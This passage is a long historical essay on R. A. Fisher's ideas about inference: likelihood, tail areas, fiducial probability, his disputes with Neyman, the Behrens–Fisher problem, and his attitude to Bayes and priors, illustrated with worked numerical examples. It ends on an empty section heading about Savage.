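The 1922 paper also gives a formula that connects likelihood with repeated sampling. In large samples, it gives the standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate from how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If 300 of 1,000 seeds germinate, the estimate of p is 0.3 and the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 0.0145. Over repeated samples, estimates would scatter around the true value with roughly this standard deviation. The likelihood also falls to about 61% of its maximum at this distance from 0.3. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior gets a posterior with nearly the same standard deviation, so a scientist could use the figure without choosing among these interpretations.

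The agreement ends when we test hypotheses by tail areas, as Fisher often did. A *tail area* is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a gardener plants twelve seeds, nine germinate, and we test the hypothesis that p is 1/2. The probability of nine or more successes in twelve is 0.073. But suppose the gardener had planned to keep planting until three seeds failed, and the third failure happened to be the twelfth seed. The tail area is then the probability of needing twelve or more seeds to reach three failures, which is 0.033. The likelihood is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ under both plans, so the choice of plan makes no difference to someone who goes by likelihood, or to a Bayesian whose prior doesn't depend on it. It changes the tail area because it determines which other samples might have occurred. Many researchers came to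 treat 0.05 as the dividing line, and by that standard they would reject the hypothesis under the second plan but not the first.

Fisher confused likelihoods with tail probabilities in the paper in which he introduced likelihood. In an example Aldrich points to, Fisher calculated a tail area of 0.142 for one hypothesis and 0.00014 for another, and concluded that the second was roughly a thousand times "less likely". By his own definition, he should have compared the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis, leaving out more extreme results that did not occur. If both tail areas come from normal curves with the same spread, the ratio of the likelihoods is between 400 and 500. Fisher would have rejected the second hypothesis either way, so the slip did no harm, but it suggests that he had not yet separated the two ideas.

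Likelihood also played a smaller part in Fisher's work than his introduction of it would suggest. Edwards, who later built a theory of inference on it, wrote that Fisher "quietly and persistently" supported it as a measure of rival hypotheses until he died. Aldrich agrees that Fisher kept declaring his support but finds that he did not develop methods to go with it. By 1922 Fisher already justified maximum likelihood mainly by sufficiency and by how the estimates behave in repeated samples.

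### How the methods spread

Stigler calls the 1922 paper arguably the century's most influential article on mathematical statistics, and *The Revolutionary Paper, 1922* (2007) describes it as the first clear framework for a general theory of inference from frequencies. But its influence spread slowly. Many of its proofs were incomplete, and most scientists with data to analyze could not have followed them.

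They were more likely to read *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, which Fisher published in 1925. He left out the mathematics and told readers which calculations to do, with worked examples. A biologist could learn from the book how to test a difference between two averages without having any opinion about priors. Savage thought that most people needed at least some of the missing proofs to master the subject, though he had met unmathematical scholars who learned a great deal from the book. His teachers, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, considered it "the serious man's introduction to statistics", as did their teacher, Harold Hotelling. Savage later taught from it.

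Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl Pearson's son, began working within Fisher's framework in 1928. Fienberg writes that they thought his ideas on significance tests lacked mathematical detail and set out to complete them. Fisher quarreled bitterly with them over the result, but researchers in psychology and many other fields adopted a mixture of the two approaches, which soon displaced inverse probability.

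Few of these researchers were likely persuaded by the argument about scales of measurement. Fisher's methods were practical and came with exact results for small samples, which earlier statisticians had mostly lacked. Switching to them often left the numerical results unchanged. Jeffreys showed in 1931 that a suitable prior leads to the same t-distribution that Fisher's readers were using. Fisher had said that inverse probability survived because its critics offered no replacement, and its rapid decline after he offered one is some evidence that he was right.

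Inverse probability did not disappear entirely during the quarter century Zabell describes. Bruno de Finetti developed a theory of subjective probability in Italy in the 1930s, and Jeffreys lectured at Cambridge to an audience that Dennis Lindley remembered as about six people. During the Second World War, Alan Turing used a Bayesian method to weigh evidence at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. When his assistant I. J. Good asked whether the method was really Bayes's theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so." But by 1950 most statisticians thought in terms of frequencies. Abraham Wald had used Bayes's theorem to find methods that perform well over repeated samples, and in 1953 George Barnard credited him with helping to rescue the theorem from "the obscurity into which it had been driven in recent years".

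## Fiducial probability, a distribution for the unknown without a prior

Inverse probability gives the probability that a parameter lies in a given range, but Fisher's likelihood does not. For that reason, Coolidge still used Bayes's formula "with a sigh" in his 1925 textbook. Rietz (1926), in *Coolidge on Probability*, repeats the joke that followed, about a thief who took a hot stove because there was nothing else to take. In a 1930 paper, Fisher complained that critics of the inverse method had until recently "put forward nothing to replace it", and he offered a way to get such probabilities without a prior.

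Zabell traces the idea to conversations at Rothamsted in the early 1920s with the biologist E. J. Maskell. Scientists often gave an estimate of an average with limits two standard errors on either side. Maskell noticed that they could replace the "two" with the exact figure from Student's t-distribution for any percentage. Fisher knew this by 1926 but did not publish it until he had a general version. He later illustrated it with Darwin's fifteen pairs of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized plants. The average difference in height was 20.93 eighths of an inch, with a standard error of 9.75. In samples of fifteen, t falls outside ±2.145 only 5% of the time, so the limits for the true difference are 0.03 and 41.83.

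### The argument of 1930

Fisher needed a continuous statistic T whose sampling distribution depends on only one unknown, θ. One example is the lifetime of a lamp. Suppose lamps of a certain type fail at a constant rate of θ per year, however old they are, so the probability of a lamp lasting longer than t years is exp(−θt). We run one lamp and record its lifetime, T.

For each possible θ, only 5% of lamps exceed a certain lifetime, which Fisher called the 95 per cent value of T. Setting exp(−θt) equal to 0.05 gives t = 3.00/θ, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00. The 95 per cent value is therefore 6 years if θ is 0.5, 3 years if θ is 1, and 2 years if θ is 1.5.

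Suppose our lamp lasts 2 years. This is the 95 per cent value when θ is 3.00/2, or about 1.50. If θ were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of lamps would last that long.

We could make it a rule to say, after every test, that θ is below 3.00/T. The rule fails when θ is more than 3.00/T. This is the same as T being more than 3.00/θ, since both mean that θT is more than 3.00, and it happens to 5% of lamps whatever θ is. So anyone who follows the rule through a long series of tests, on lamps of one type or many, will be right 95% of the time without using a prior.

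Fisher then applied this percentage to the particular case. Given T = 2, he would say that θ has a 95% fiducial probability of being below 1.50. Repeating the calculation for every percentage gives a *fiducial distribution* for θ, in which the probability that θ is below c is 1 − exp(−2c). For example, θ has an even chance of being below 0.35. Fisher's argument about scales does not apply to this distribution, because someone who works with the average lifetime, 1/θ, finds a 95% probability that it is more than 0.67 years, which is equivalent to θ being below 1.50.

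Fisher's example was the correlation coefficient in samples of four pairs. If the population correlation, ρ, is zero, the sample correlation, r, exceeds 0.900 in 5 per cent of samples. This 95 per cent value of r rises to 0.976 if ρ is 0.54 and to 0.990 if ρ is 0.76. F. E. Allan had calculated a table of these values from the distribution Fisher found in 1915. Here T rises with θ, so the argument gives a lower limit instead of an upper one. Someone who observes r = 0.99 reads the table backwards and finds a "fiducial 5 per cent" value for ρ of about 0.765. The true ρ can be lower than that only if r exceeded its 95 per cent value, which happens once in 20 trials. "In this sense", Fisher wrote, ρ has a probability of 1 in 20 of being less than 0.765.

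Fisher thought earlier writers had missed the argument because they mostly studied counts, which do not vary continuously. If half of a batch would germinate and the gardener plants three seeds, the chance that all three germinate is 1/8 and the chance that at least two do is 1/2. No count has exactly a 5% chance of being reached or exceeded, so there is no 95% value to invert. The 1930 argument therefore did not apply to estimating an unknown proportion, the problem for which Bayes had imagined his table.

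### From many samples to one

The argument is ordinary probability theory up to the point where the rule is right 95% of the time. T varies from lamp to lamp while θ stays fixed, and θT has the same distribution whatever θ is. Statisticians call a quantity like θT a *pivot*. As Dawid (2020) explains in *Fiducial inference then and now*, Fisher went further and treated the pivot's distribution as still valid after he had seen the data. Once we know that T is 2, the pivot is 2θ, which can have a distribution only if θ has one. But in the calculation that gave us the 95%, only T varied.

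The step can lead to a wrong answer when we know more about the lamps. Suppose a warehouse holds equal numbers of two kinds of lamp that look the same, one with a θ of 0.5 and the other with a θ of 2. The rule fails for lamps with a θ of 0.5 that last more than 6 years, and for lamps with a θ of 2 that last more than a year and a half. That is 5% of each kind, so the rule is right 95% of the time. But Bayes's theorem shows that among the lamps that last almost exactly 2 years, about 17% have a θ of 2. The rule fails for these lamps because it puts the upper limit for θ at 1.50.

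Fisher knew this in 1930 and did not think it was a problem. He pointed out that under some prior for ρ, the inverse probability of ρ being below 0.765, given r = 0.99, is 10% instead of 5%. This means that if we repeatedly picked a population at random, drew four pairs from it, and kept only the samples in which r was exactly 0.99, ρ would be below 0.765 in 10% of them. The fiducial 5% refers to all samples of four pairs, with the limit recalculated for each one. Both statements can be true because they describe different collections of samples, and Fisher concluded that the two kinds of probability differ in their "logical meaning".

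He also thought the fiducial statement was more useful, because in practice our samples all give different values of r. This was a reasonable point, since hardly anyone collects a long series of samples that all have a correlation of exactly 0.99. But a scientist who has just found r = 0.99 wants to know about the population that sample came from. If the 5% describes only how the rule performs over all samples, it does not answer the question likelihood had left open.

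Fisher seems to have wanted both meanings. He defined probability as a frequency but also called it a measure of rational belief, and Zabell compares the two roles to Jekyll and Hyde. In a 1934 letter to Jeffreys, Fisher imagined a traveler who parachutes at random into a circular city and lands one kilometer from its center. From this one landing, he calculated that the fiducial probability of this particular city's radius exceeding R kilometers is 1/R². The median radius is then √2 kilometers, the mean radius is 2 kilometers, and the mean area is infinite.

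### Neyman's confidence intervals

In June 1934 Jerzy Neyman read a paper on sampling methods, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), to the Royal Statistical Society. It included his own version of the argument, which starts with a prior and shows that we don't need to know it. For each possible θ, we choose a range that would contain the result at least 95% of the time if that θ were the true value. The overall chance that the result falls in the range for the true θ is an average of these probabilities, so it is also at least 95%, whatever the prior. After the experiment, we list every θ whose range includes the observed result. These values form a *confidence interval*.

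For problems like the lamp, Neyman's limits are the same as Fisher's, as Neyman acknowledged. He called the solution "not less than a revolution in the theory of statistics" and credited it to Fisher. But he avoided the word "fiducial", which he thought had led people to suppose that Fisher meant a new kind of probability. He also insisted that the 95% applies to the whole system of intervals, not to any one of them. He compared the 95% to a bank's interest rate, which the bank fixes for a long period.

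In the discussion afterwards, Fisher agreed with Neyman that a fiducial probability was an ordinary probability, and said that this was a reason for calling it one. Professor Bowley had already reminded the meeting that Neyman's term "confidence" also appeared in the phrase "confidence trick". Neyman replied that his term meant the chosen probability of being right "when applying a certain rule of behaviour", and was not a synonym for probability. For Neyman, then, it was the probability that a rule succeeds, whereas Fisher had been calling it a probability about the parameter.

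Fisher praised the clarity of Neyman's argument but thought its generality had drawbacks. One was that it gave only inequalities for counts. If none of the gardener's three seeds germinates, Neyman's method can give an upper limit of 0.63 for p, since (1 − p)³ is then 0.05. But if p is actually 0.7, limits calculated this way fall below p only when no seed germinates, which happens 2.7% of the time, and if p is 0.5 they never do. Fisher wondered whether exact statements were impossible, and if so, whether these were the closest possible inequalities.

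He was more worried that different intervals might contradict each other. Suppose we run two lamps of the same type, and they last 1 year and 3 years. From the total of 4 years, the 95% upper limit for θ is 1.19. If we use only the shorter lifetime, the limit is 1.50, because the first of two lamps fails at a rate of 2θ. Both rules give a limit above θ in 95% of repeated samples. But if we turn them into distributions for θ, the probability that θ is above 1.19 is 5% under the first distribution and about 9% under the second.

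Fisher's answer was to use only statistics that contain all the information in the sample. For the lamps, that means the total, which is a sufficient statistic. He had said in 1930 that T should be the maximum likelihood estimate, but he did not explain why, and he later regretted not making the requirement clearer. Fisher (1935), in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, illustrates this with the two estimates of spread from his correspondence with Eddington. A version of Student's t can be built on either estimate, and each gives a different distribution for the mean. He wrote that using the less informative estimate means throwing away part of the data and treating the rest as if it were the whole.

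Neyman thought a poor choice of statistic would make the intervals wider than necessary but not wrong. If a fiducial probability is only the success rate of a rule, he was right, because two rules can both succeed 95% of the time and still give different limits. The limits of 1.19 and 1.50 contradict each other only if each is meant to describe how probable the values of θ are, given these two lamps. Fisher's demand for sufficient statistics therefore suggests that he already wanted more from the argument than a success rate.

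Fisher and Neyman had been polite to each other in 1934, but relations broke down the next March, when Fisher harshly criticized another of Neyman's papers. In an article later that year, Fisher accused Neyman of proving "a host of probability statements many of which are mutually inconsistent".

### Several unknowns and the Behrens–Fisher problem

In 1934 Fisher also doubted whether the argument could cover several parameters at once. A year later he had a joint fiducial distribution for the mean and standard deviation of a normal population. He worked out what could be inferred from one sample about the mean and standard deviation of a second, then let the second sample grow without limit, so that its mean and standard deviation became those of the population. He wrote that "in general, it appears" the same could be done for other sets of parameters if the statistics contained all the information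 and the right pivots existed. He gave no proof, and in a footnote added when the paper was reprinted, he told readers to insert "likely" after "appears".

Fisher treated the joint distribution as an ordinary one, from which he could calculate the distribution of any combination of the parameters. This can go wrong even with one parameter. Suppose we take a single measurement x from a normal population with a standard deviation of 1. The fiducial distribution of the mean, μ, is then a normal curve centered on x. From it we can calculate a distribution for μ² and find the value that μ² has a 95% probability of exceeding, which is always above zero. The statement that μ² exceeds this value should be right 95% of the time, but if μ is zero, it is wrong every time.

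The statistician Maurice Bartlett noticed this gap in 1939, but Fisher quickly showed that Bartlett's example, μ + σ, posed no difficulty. According to Zabell, sums of multiples of μ and σ later proved to be the only combinations for which the method always works.

Bartlett had already raised a more damaging objection in 1936. Fisher had applied his method to the difference between the means of two normal populations whose spreads may be unequal. He wrote the first population's mean as μ = x̄ + st, where x̄ is the sample average, s is its estimated standard error, and t has Student's distribution. He wrote the second population's mean as μ′ = x̄′ + s′t′. The true difference differs from the observed difference by s′t′ − st. We know s and s′, so we can calculate the distribution of this quantity. W.-V. Behrens had published an equivalent test in 1929, and the question of how to compare the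 two means became known as the *Behrens–Fisher problem*.

Bartlett pointed out that Fisher's limits do not miss the true difference at the stated rate if we keep sampling the same two populations. With two observations from each population, the 95% limits are the observed difference plus or minus 12.7 times (s + s′). They miss about 5% of the time if one population varies far more than the other, but only about 0.4% of the time if both vary equally. The limits err on the side of caution, but Fisher had explained fiducial probability in 1930 by this kind of rate, so he now had to give up either his solution or that explanation.

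Fisher kept the solution. In 1937 he objected that Bartlett had brought fixed values of the parameters into the argument, although Fisher's own 1930 argument had done the same. By 1939 he had dropped this reply. He wrote instead that the question was what we may infer from "a unique pair of samples", and that other samples we might have drawn from the same populations were "really extraneous to the discussion". Zabell calls this a major shift. He thinks one contributing factor was Fisher's correspondence from 1937 to 1942 with Jeffreys, who had derived the same limits from a prior.

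Fisher's obituary of Gosset, also from 1939, contains a similar change. He wrote that, given two observations from any continuous population, the probability is 1/2 that the population's median lies between them. This is true on average over all pairs of observations. But as Zabell notes, Fisher had ridiculed Jeffreys in 1933 for a very similar claim about three measurements, and his objection applies here too, since two observations that are far apart are more likely to have the median between them than two that are close together.

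### The letters to Fréchet and the book of 1956

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet asked Fisher to explain all this in letters in 1940. Fisher's answers were inconsistent with what he had just published. In January he told Fréchet, as he had told his readers in 1930, that a fiducial statement does not treat the observed statistic as fixed and has a different logical content from an inverse probability. In February he added that fiducial inferences were "certainly not" about how a parameter varies among samples chosen to give the same estimate. He was even willing to let Fréchet regard the frequency as an arbitrary definition of "fiducial probability".

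Fréchet kept asking what justified applying the general rate to a particular case. Fisher eventually answered that the sample in hand could be regarded as "an event drawn at random from the population investigated", so the rate for the whole population applied to it. But in the warehouse example, a lamp that lasts 2 years is a random draw from all the lamps, for which the rule fails 5% of the time, and it also belongs to the group that lasts 2 years, for which the rule fails 17% of the time. Fisher had not said why we should use 5% rather than 17%. Fréchet also consulted many other people, but Stigler reports that he made little progress.

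Neyman had been rejecting the fiducial argument in print since 1941. In 1945 Fisher restated it with two observations and the population median. In repeated sampling, both observations fall above the median a quarter of the time. Fisher then took two given observations, "now regarded as fixed parameters", and concluded that the median had a probability of 1/4 of being below both. He wrote that only someone willing to reject "this simple argument" could deny that data yield probabilities for parameters.

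In 1955 Fisher again criticized Neyman, this time for accepting a general formula giving a 95% probability that μ lies between two limits, but denying that the formula still held when the limits were numbers such as 92.99 and 93.01. To Fisher this was like accepting the premises of a syllogism and refusing the conclusion. Neyman (1956) replies in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* that true probability statements about random variables usually stop being true when we replace the variables with particular values. For example, before we throw a die, the probability that it will land on six is 1/6. If we throw a four and put that into the statement, we get the false claim that four equals six with probability 1/6. The case of μ is less obvious because we never find out its value, but Fisher still needed a reason why substitution was valid there.

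He thought he had found one by the following year. In his book *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, which Zabell quotes at length, Fisher conceded that the step from the general rate to the particular case "certainly deserves to be examined". He wrote that the argument needs the "absence of knowledge a priori as a distinctive datum", and that he had failed to see this in 1930. He added that he had for a time believed fiducial and inverse probabilities differed in logical content, but that there were "in reality no grounds for any such distinction".

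This reversed what he had said about the correlation of 0.99. In 1930 he held that the fiducial 5% and the inverse 10% could both be true, even for someone who knew the prior. By 1956 he held that anyone who knew the prior had to use the 10%, and that only someone with no prior knowledge could use the fiducial figure. By the 1956 rule, someone who knows what is in the warehouse should say that θ has a 17% probability of being above 1.50 for a lamp that lasted 2 years, and only someone who knows nothing about the lamps may say 5%.

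Readers could easily have missed how recent the change was. In the 1953 edition of *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher still wrote that the two kinds of statement had a different logical "content", but in the next edition, in 1960, he changed the word to "basis". In a 1954 letter he claimed to have warned readers in 1930 that the fiducial distribution was invalid for anyone with prior knowledge, but Zabell finds that the 1930 paper takes the opposite position.

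The new condition meets the objection from the warehouse, but it is in tension with Fisher's earlier criticism of Bayes. In 1922 he had complained that the uniform prior drew exact knowledge from complete ignorance. Now he was using ignorance as a premise in an argument that ended in an exact distribution. He could have answered that the numbers come from the sampling distribution of T and that ignorance only allows us to apply them to the sample in hand, but he still had to show that it does allow this. He argued that someone without prior knowledge cannot pick out any class of samples in which the rate would be different, a claim that later proved false even for Student's t.

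## The priors Fisher accepted, and what kind of frequentist he was

In the 1956 book that made ignorance a condition of the fiducial argument, Fisher also said that we should use Bayes's theorem if we know how often each value of a parameter occurs in the population it came from. He had thought so for at least thirty years. In his 1925 textbook, quoted by Aldrich, he wrote that the theory of inverse probability "must be wholly rejected", but on the same page he made an exception for the "trivial case" of a population drawn from a super-population that we know accurately. In 1930 he added that the calculation in such a case "is not inverse probability strictly speaking". He kept that name for arguments with an assumed prior, so he could use Bayes's theorem and still condemn inverse probability.

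### Black and brown mice

Fisher took his example from genetics. Barker and Evans (2001), in *The Probability of Mr Bayes*, say it appears in the second chapter of his book and complain that he did not describe the experiment clearly. The University of Bath's *Solution Sheet Zero* works through a fuller version as a student exercise.

A pair of genes determines whether certain mice are black or brown. Each gene is either B or b, a mouse gets one from each parent, and only a mouse with two b's is brown. If both parents are hybrids (Bb), their offspring are BB, Bb and bb in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. A black mouse from this cross can't be bb, so it is pure-bred (BB) with probability 1/3 and a hybrid with probability 2/3. These probabilities are the prior, and they come from the laws of inheritance.

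To learn more, we mate the mouse with a brown one, which can pass on only b. If our mouse is pure-bred, all its offspring will be black. If it is a hybrid, each one has an even chance of being brown, so a single brown offspring would prove that it is a hybrid. Suppose there are seven offspring and all are black. A pure-bred mouse always gives this result, and a hybrid gives it once in 2⁷, or 128, times. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the mouse is pure-bred is now

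(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/128) = 64/65

We can get the same answer by counting mice. Among 192 black mice with hybrid parents, we expect 64 to be pure-bred and 128 to be hybrids. If we test them all, the 64 pure-bred mice and about one of the hybrids will have seven black offspring. So 64 of these 65 mice are pure-bred. The prior and the posterior are both shares of a population of mice, so Fisher could accept them without changing his definition of probability.

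Someone who sees the same litter but doesn't know the mouse's parents has no prior. They can still say that "pure-bred" has 128 times the likelihood of "hybrid", or that a hybrid would rarely produce such a litter. By Fisher's standard, they can't assume the two were equally probable beforehand just because they know nothing about the parents. Assuming equal priors makes little difference after seven black offspring, when it gives a probability of 128/129 that the mouse is pure-bred. But after only one, it gives 2/3, whereas the probability for a mouse known to have hybrid parents is 1/2. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* describes maximum likelihood and significance tests as Fisher's substitutes for Bayesian inference wherever observed frequencies don't support a prior.

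Barker and Evans would reject the prior even for a mouse with known parents, because they think it is a fallacy to apply the distribution of a population to an individual from it. But a breeder who has to bet on many such mice, and knows only their parents, will do well to give each a 1/3 chance of being pure-bred. The objection has more force when we know something else about the individual, as we do once the mouse has had a litter, but Bayes's theorem takes that into account.

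It is less clear what Fisher should have said about priors based on general experience, such as the one Karl Pearson's group had used for the correlation between parents and children. These priors were also based on real frequencies, but the frequencies came from whatever correlations biometricians had happened to measure, and nobody had drawn the new population at random from the ones already measured. A mouse, by contrast, gets its genes from its parents by a random process that breeders can repeat.

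Egon Pearson's attempt to test the uniform prior by experiment has the same difficulty. Fisher discussed the attempt in *Bayes' Theorem and the Fourfold Table*, where he described Laplace's assumption as a claim that "for events in general" all probabilities occur equally often. Testing that claim requires deciding which events to collect, and a different collection could give a different answer.

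### Why Fisher admired Bayes and blamed Laplace

Fisher thought Bayes's table worked like the mating of the mice, since the first ball selects a population and we know how often it selects each one. When he first wrote about Bayes, in 1921 and 1922, he was mostly interested in Bayes's mistake. Aldrich shows how Fisher's opinion of Bayes rose later. By 1930 Fisher had read Laplace's *Philosophical Essay*, apparently the only work of Laplace's he knew well, and had begun to contrast him with Bayes. In 1935 he wrote that Bayes deserved a place in the history of science for seeing the need for an exact theory of reasoning from observations. He also thought Bayes deserved "honourable remembrance" for being ready to suppress his own solution.

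Fisher was harshest about Laplace in his 1936 Harvard lecture, where he accused him of "cruelly twisting the definition of probability itself" to accommodate Bayes's doubtful axiom. He thought mathematicians had trusted Laplace and so taught the doctrine for two generations without questioning it. Twenty years later Fisher was milder, and wrote only that Laplace had needed a definition wide enough for his many applications.

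This version of history suited Fisher, who wanted to keep Bayes's problem and mathematics but did not want probability to mean degree of belief. If Bayes had thought of probability as frequency and doubted his own axiom, then Fisher was completing his work, and Laplace was to blame for what had gone wrong in between.

The evidence that Bayes thought in frequencies is weak. His definition of probability relied on fair prices, and we can put a fair price on something that will happen only once. In 1956 Fisher quoted this definition and treated it as equivalent to a limiting relative frequency. Aldrich says Fisher had been implying this for thirty years, but "it is still a shock to see him write it." Fisher was also unfair to Laplace, whose work he had never studied closely and thought largely "fallacious rubbish". Hald, who had studied it, concluded that later statistics was mostly footnotes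 to Laplace.

### A radioactive source in place of the table

Breeders can often find out a mouse's parentage, but most parameters have no comparable history from which to get a prior. In 1956 Fisher suggested that an extra experiment could sometimes supply one. His example used two kinds of observation on radioactive particles. He derived a fiducial distribution for the unknown rate from one kind, then used Bayes's theorem to combine it, as the prior, with the likelihood from the other.

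A simple version shows how close this is to Bayes's table. Suppose a source emits particles at an unknown constant rate of θ per second, and we wait 10 seconds for the first one. The mathematics is the same as for the lamp that lasted 2 years, so the fiducial probability that θ is below c is 1 − exp(−10c). We then watch the source for three more periods of 10 seconds, and record only whether each period is silent. The chance of a silent period is

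p = exp(−10θ)

For p to be less than some number x, θ must be greater than −(log x)/10. The fiducial probability of this is exp(log x), which is x. So p has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, as it does on Bayes's table. If two of the three periods are silent, the posterior density is 12p²(1 − p), the same as for the gardener's three seeds. Here p is more than one half if the source emits fewer than about 0.069 particles per second, and the probability of this is again 11/16.

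The first wait corresponds to Bayes's first ball. Each later period is silent if a new wait would be longer than the first, just as each later throw on the table lands on one side of the line or the other.

Nobody tells Bayes's observer where the first ball stopped, but we know that the first wait was 10 seconds. To treat p as uniform once we know this, we have to move from a claim about many samples to a claim about the one we have, which is the step in the fiducial argument that Neyman rejected. So the experiment provides a prior only for people who already accept that argument.

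Fisher only later claimed that this was Bayes's own method. Aldrich traces the claim to Dennis Lindley's 1957 review of the book, in which Lindley gave a counterexample to Fisher's belief that fiducial probabilities obey Bayes's theorem. The review annoyed Fisher, and while discussing with George Barnard how to answer it, he decided that he had been "doing almost exactly what Bayes had done". In the 1959 edition he wrote that his example was Bayes's method, "replacing the billiard table by a radioactive source". He did not explain how this fitted his older reading, in which the first ball selects one population from many, when the radioactive source has a single rate that was not drawn from a population.

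Barnard later looked into the claim and found some merit in it. But few scientists can run an extra experiment of this kind, and Fisher did not suggest that most could.

### The probability of a single throw

Fisher's definition of probability is the best reason for calling him a frequentist. After reading *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (Fisher, 1935) to the Royal Statistical Society, he told the meeting that by probability he meant "that objective quality of the individual which corresponds to frequency in the population". The frequency belongs to the population, but Fisher wanted to apply it to the individual. Neyman would not do the same with his 95% confidence level, which he refused to treat as the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value.

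In *The Nature of Probability*, Fisher (1958) gives three conditions under which we may assign a probability to a single case. We need a well-defined reference set, such as all the throws of a die, in which we can measure how often the event happens. The case must belong to that set. And we must be unable to recognize a relevant subset, meaning a smaller group that also contains the case but in which the event happens at a different rate.

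Suppose a registrar's records show that 51% of babies are boys. Before a birth, the registrar can say the probability of a boy is 51%. But if this is a first birth, and boys are more common among first births, the registrar should use the figure for first births.

With a die, we can recognize the throws made on Fridays, but they have the usual share of aces. The throws that come up odd have twice the usual share, but nobody can pick them out in advance. Fisher then imagined a gambler who brings along a student with a gift for precognition, who nudges him when an ace is coming. If a third of the throws after a nudge are aces, the probability of an ace after a nudge is 1/3 for this gambler, but still 1/6 for anyone who doesn't know about the nudges.

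So two people can give different probabilities for the same throw, and both can be right. Each probability is still a frequency in some set of throws, but the right set depends on what the person knows. This brings Fisher closer to Laplace than he would have liked. Fisher himself called the condition about subsets "a postulate of ignorance".

He also made fun of textbooks that define probability by what happens as the number of throws tends to infinity. A gambler could never finish the throws this definition requires, and however many he made, he would learn nothing about the next one.

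Fisher applied the same idea to sampling distributions. In his 1936 lecture he borrowed an example from Venn. Englishmen die at a higher rate in Madeira than in England, but people with tuberculosis die at a lower rate in Madeira. If we are advising an Englishman who has tuberculosis, we can't go by the figures for Englishmen in general. Similarly, Fisher thought we should judge an estimate by samples that resemble ours in ways that affect its accuracy.

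We can see what this means with the random lines drawn through a point one unit from a long straight line. Suppose we draw two of them and use the midpoint of their crossings to estimate m, the position opposite the point. Over all pairs of lines, we have to go 6.3 units to either side of the midpoint to include m 90% of the time. But the midpoint's accuracy depends on the gap between the crossings. When the crossings are 0.2 units apart, 1.4 units is enough, and when they are 2 units apart, 2.0 units is enough. The gap is an *ancillary statistic*. Its distribution doesn't depend on m, so it gives no information about m by itself, but we can use the gap to judge how accurate our estimate is.

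An interval that always extends 6.3 units each way has the correct success rate but is far too wide for most pairs of lines. Efron uses the same type of curve to explain Fisher's complaint that Neyman's followers could be "accurate without being correct". Fisher still used frequencies here, but only among samples with the same gap as his own.

### Tests as evidence and tests as decisions

Fisher's significance tests depend on how often a result would occur in repeated samples, which is another reason to call him a frequentist. But he disagreed with Neyman about the purpose of such tests.

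Suppose a seed merchant plants twelve seeds from every batch and rejects the batch if three or more fail to germinate. If 95% of a batch would germinate, the merchant will wrongly reject it about 2% of the time. If only 60% would, the merchant will wrongly accept it about 8% of the time. Neyman and Egon Pearson called these errors of the first and second kind, and looked for the rule that makes errors of the second kind as rare as possible for a given rate of the first. Abraham Wald later assigned a loss to each mistake and treated the choice of a test as a choice of the best policy.

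Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, attacked the idea that scientists' tests are "some kind of acceptance procedure" that leads to decisions. He wrote that this idea had "originated in several misapprehensions". A merchant testing goods deals with a long series of batches and has to do something with each. A scientist usually has one experiment and wants to know how strong the evidence is. They don't have to accept or reject anything permanently. They also may not know what the result will be used for, so they can't say what the consequences of a mistake would be.

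Neyman (1956) observed that Fisher had mentioned him more than anyone else and with "the more expressive invectives". He also pointed out that the idea of assigning a loss to faulty judgments went back to Laplace and then Gauss. Fisher himself had told his Harvard audience how Gauss came to care less about finding the most probable value than about reducing the harm done by errors. In 1957 Neyman still described the outcome of a test as "an act of will", a choice to take a particular action, and denied that it was any sort of reasoning.

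Egon Pearson seems to have been closer to Fisher. Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson wanted tests to help scientists learn from experiments, for instance by separating genuine effects from spurious ones, while still controlling how often they would be wrong. On this reading, he did not think of tests as routines for accepting and rejecting hypotheses, so Fisher's criticism applies better to Neyman and Wald than to him.

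By 1958 Fisher was warning that American universities might send out clever young men with "a dense fog in the place where their brains ought to be", but he was partly responsible for the view he was attacking. In 1922 he had judged estimates by how they vary over repeated samples, and in 1930 he had explained fiducial probability by the success rate of a rule, so Neyman could reasonably think he was developing Fisher's ideas.

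### Between the schools

Fisher's support for likelihood also makes him an unusual frequentist, because likelihood does not depend on results that might have occurred but didn't. The encyclopedia article *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)* notes that in places in his 1956 book Fisher explicitly accepted that such results are irrelevant. But he never gave up tail areas, which depend on them.

Fisher might have replied that different problems need different measures of uncertainty, whereas Jeffreys would have used probability for all of them. At Harvard, Fisher had doubted whether even probability and likelihood together would be enough for every case. In the 1956 book he tried to say when each kind of inference is appropriate, from Bayes's theorem when we know the frequencies to likelihood alone when we have nothing better.

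Fisher reportedly told Jeffreys that he agreed with him more than with Neyman's school. If the story is true, the remark is easy to understand. Although the two men still disagreed about priors, both wanted to know what a scientist should conclude from the data in hand, and by the late 1930s they had reached the same limits for the Behrens–Fisher problem.

Efron compares Bayesians and frequentists on four scales and places Fisher on each. Fisher is firmly on the frequentist side in wanting conclusions that would persuade scientists in general, whereas Savage's kind of Bayesian helps one person decide. He is on the Bayesian side in wanting to combine all the available information, though Efron quotes two of his colleagues who thought he was at his best with small, self-contained sets of data. He is slightly nearer the Bayesians in wanting his conclusions to be consistent with each other, and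 about halfway between the two in how much risk he would take in an analysis. Efron thinks it is a mistake to look for a coherent philosophy in Fisher's ideas, and calls them a collection of "extremely shrewd compromises".

Zabell (1992) is more severe. He finds that Fisher's attempt in the mid-1950s to explain the fiducial argument as clearly as he could revealed that his new intuitions about it were "fundamentally incoherent". Efron and Zabell can both be right, because they are judging different things. A statistician can use likelihood for one problem and a significance test for another, and each may work well. But the fiducial argument was supposed to give a probability for a particular parameter, and for that Fisher needed consistent premises.

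## Savage's omelet remark and the argument behind it

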